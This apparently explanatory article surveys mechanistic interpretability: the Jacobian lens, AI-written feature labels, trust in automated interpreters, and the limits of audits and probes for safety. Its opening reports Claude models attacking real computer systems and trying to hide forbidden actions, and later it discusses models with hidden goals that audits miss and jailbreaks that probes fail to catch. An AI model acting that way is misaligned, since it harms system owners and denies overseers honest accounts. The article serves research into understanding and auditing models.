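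Lindsey's reasons are more about urgency than disappointment. Recent Claude models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the models were "thinking" at the time. Models' written reasoning is also becoming a less reliable guide to this. Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps.

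One newer tool, the Jacobian lens, reads out the concepts a model represents partway through its layers. A Jacobian is a table of rates of change. Here, it records how later parts of the model would respond to small changes in a layer's activations. The lens averages these tables over many positions in text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some positions give very noisy tables. Their improved version sorts the activations into clusters and mostly discards the clusters that give poor readings, and it shows the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably. On the Dallas prompt, such a tool should ideally show "Texas". That would confirm that the model had represented the state, but researchers would still need a graph to show how it arrived at that concept.

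In a November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues ask whether understanding models makes them safer. They consider it an achievement that researchers can extract features from models with billions of weights, but say it is unclear whether current methods suit the failures that matter most, those that behavioural tests miss. They treat the ambitious and pragmatic approaches as two of six directions for the field. They also warn that partial or mistaken explanations can create false confidence. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, from September 2026, gives an example. Researchers thought one feature meant "God", but such a feature might respond to any vaguely awe-inspiring text, or to text with no apparent connection to God.

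### When AI does the interpreting

People could not read the texts for 30 million features, so researchers use language models to write and grade the labels. The average grade can be misleading. Suppose 99 features each fire on one token in a thousand and have perfect labels, while one feature fires on every token and has a useless label. The average grade is 99%, but it drops to 9% when each feature is weighted by how often it fires, because the useless label covers most of the activity. Smith and colleagues recommend considering this weighted average.

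Labels can also be wrong in ways that are hard to notice. Ameisen and colleagues first labeled the pair feature for 6 and 9 as a feature for sums ending in 5. Both features tend to appear just before a 5, so an AI that reads only the examples could easily make the same mistake. The researchers corrected the label after plotting their addition features against every pair of numbers up to 99. They could test every sum, but nobody can list every situation in which a model might refuse a request.

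AI agents can now carry out some whole investigations, which *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* counts among the field's successes. *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* (Barez, 2026) proposes a system that would go further. A doctor or another expert could ask why a model behaved as it did, get an answer in their own field's terms, and order a correction without knowing anything about the model's internals.

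Whether an explanation that only a machine can follow counts as understanding depends on what the expert wants. A mechanic who replaces whichever part a diagnostic computer names can repair a car without knowing what the part does, but we would not say the mechanic understands the engine. Such an explanation could similarly help people predict or repair a model without telling them what its parts are for.

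They would also have to trust the interpreter, which is another trained network. Haiku's account of carrying the 1 was clear and plausible but wrong. People can guard against such errors without following the whole explanation, by asking the interpreter to predict the effect of changing a particular feature and then making the change. This tests only the parts of the explanation that somebody thinks to check, but the same is true when people write the explanations.

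### Prediction, parts and guarantees

Research on large models has been most successful at explaining what their parts do. In one of Lindsey and colleagues' examples, the prompt described a pregnant patient with high blood pressure, a headache and pain under the ribs, and Haiku suggested asking about her vision. The prompt never mentioned pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy, but features for it were active. When the researchers suppressed them, the model instead suggested asking about loss of appetite, which fits the gallbladder and bile-duct disorders that were also among its candidate diagnoses. This result supported their account of what the pre-eclampsia features did in that answer.

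The graphs have a more mixed record on prediction. They predict the effects of changing a feature fairly well a few layers later, but much less well many layers later. Each graph also describes only one prompt. Knowing how Haiku adds 36 and 59 helps to predict its behaviour on the *Polymer* citation only if one already knows that it will treat the citation as a sum. A simple probe or an ordinary test is usually better for predicting how a model will respond to a broad class of prompts.

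Current methods cannot guarantee that a model is safe. Lindsey and colleagues say that finding nothing wrong with a model would be only weak evidence of its safety, since their methods could easily have missed a problem. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous hidden goal, and that an audit would miss such a goal 80% of the time. If the audit finds nothing, the chance falls only to 0.08/(0.08 + 0.90), or about 8%. If the audit missed just 1% of such goals, the chance would fall to about 0.1%. Nobody knows the real miss rate for a commercial model, because measuring it would require knowing which models have hidden goals.

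A linear probe for detecting harmful requests takes little compute and works without anyone understanding the rest of the model, but it doesn't offer even the limited guarantee of a thermal fuse in a small oven. An engineer knows the temperature at which the fuse will melt, whereas the evidence for the probe comes from prompts people have already tried, and it may not detect a new jailbreak.
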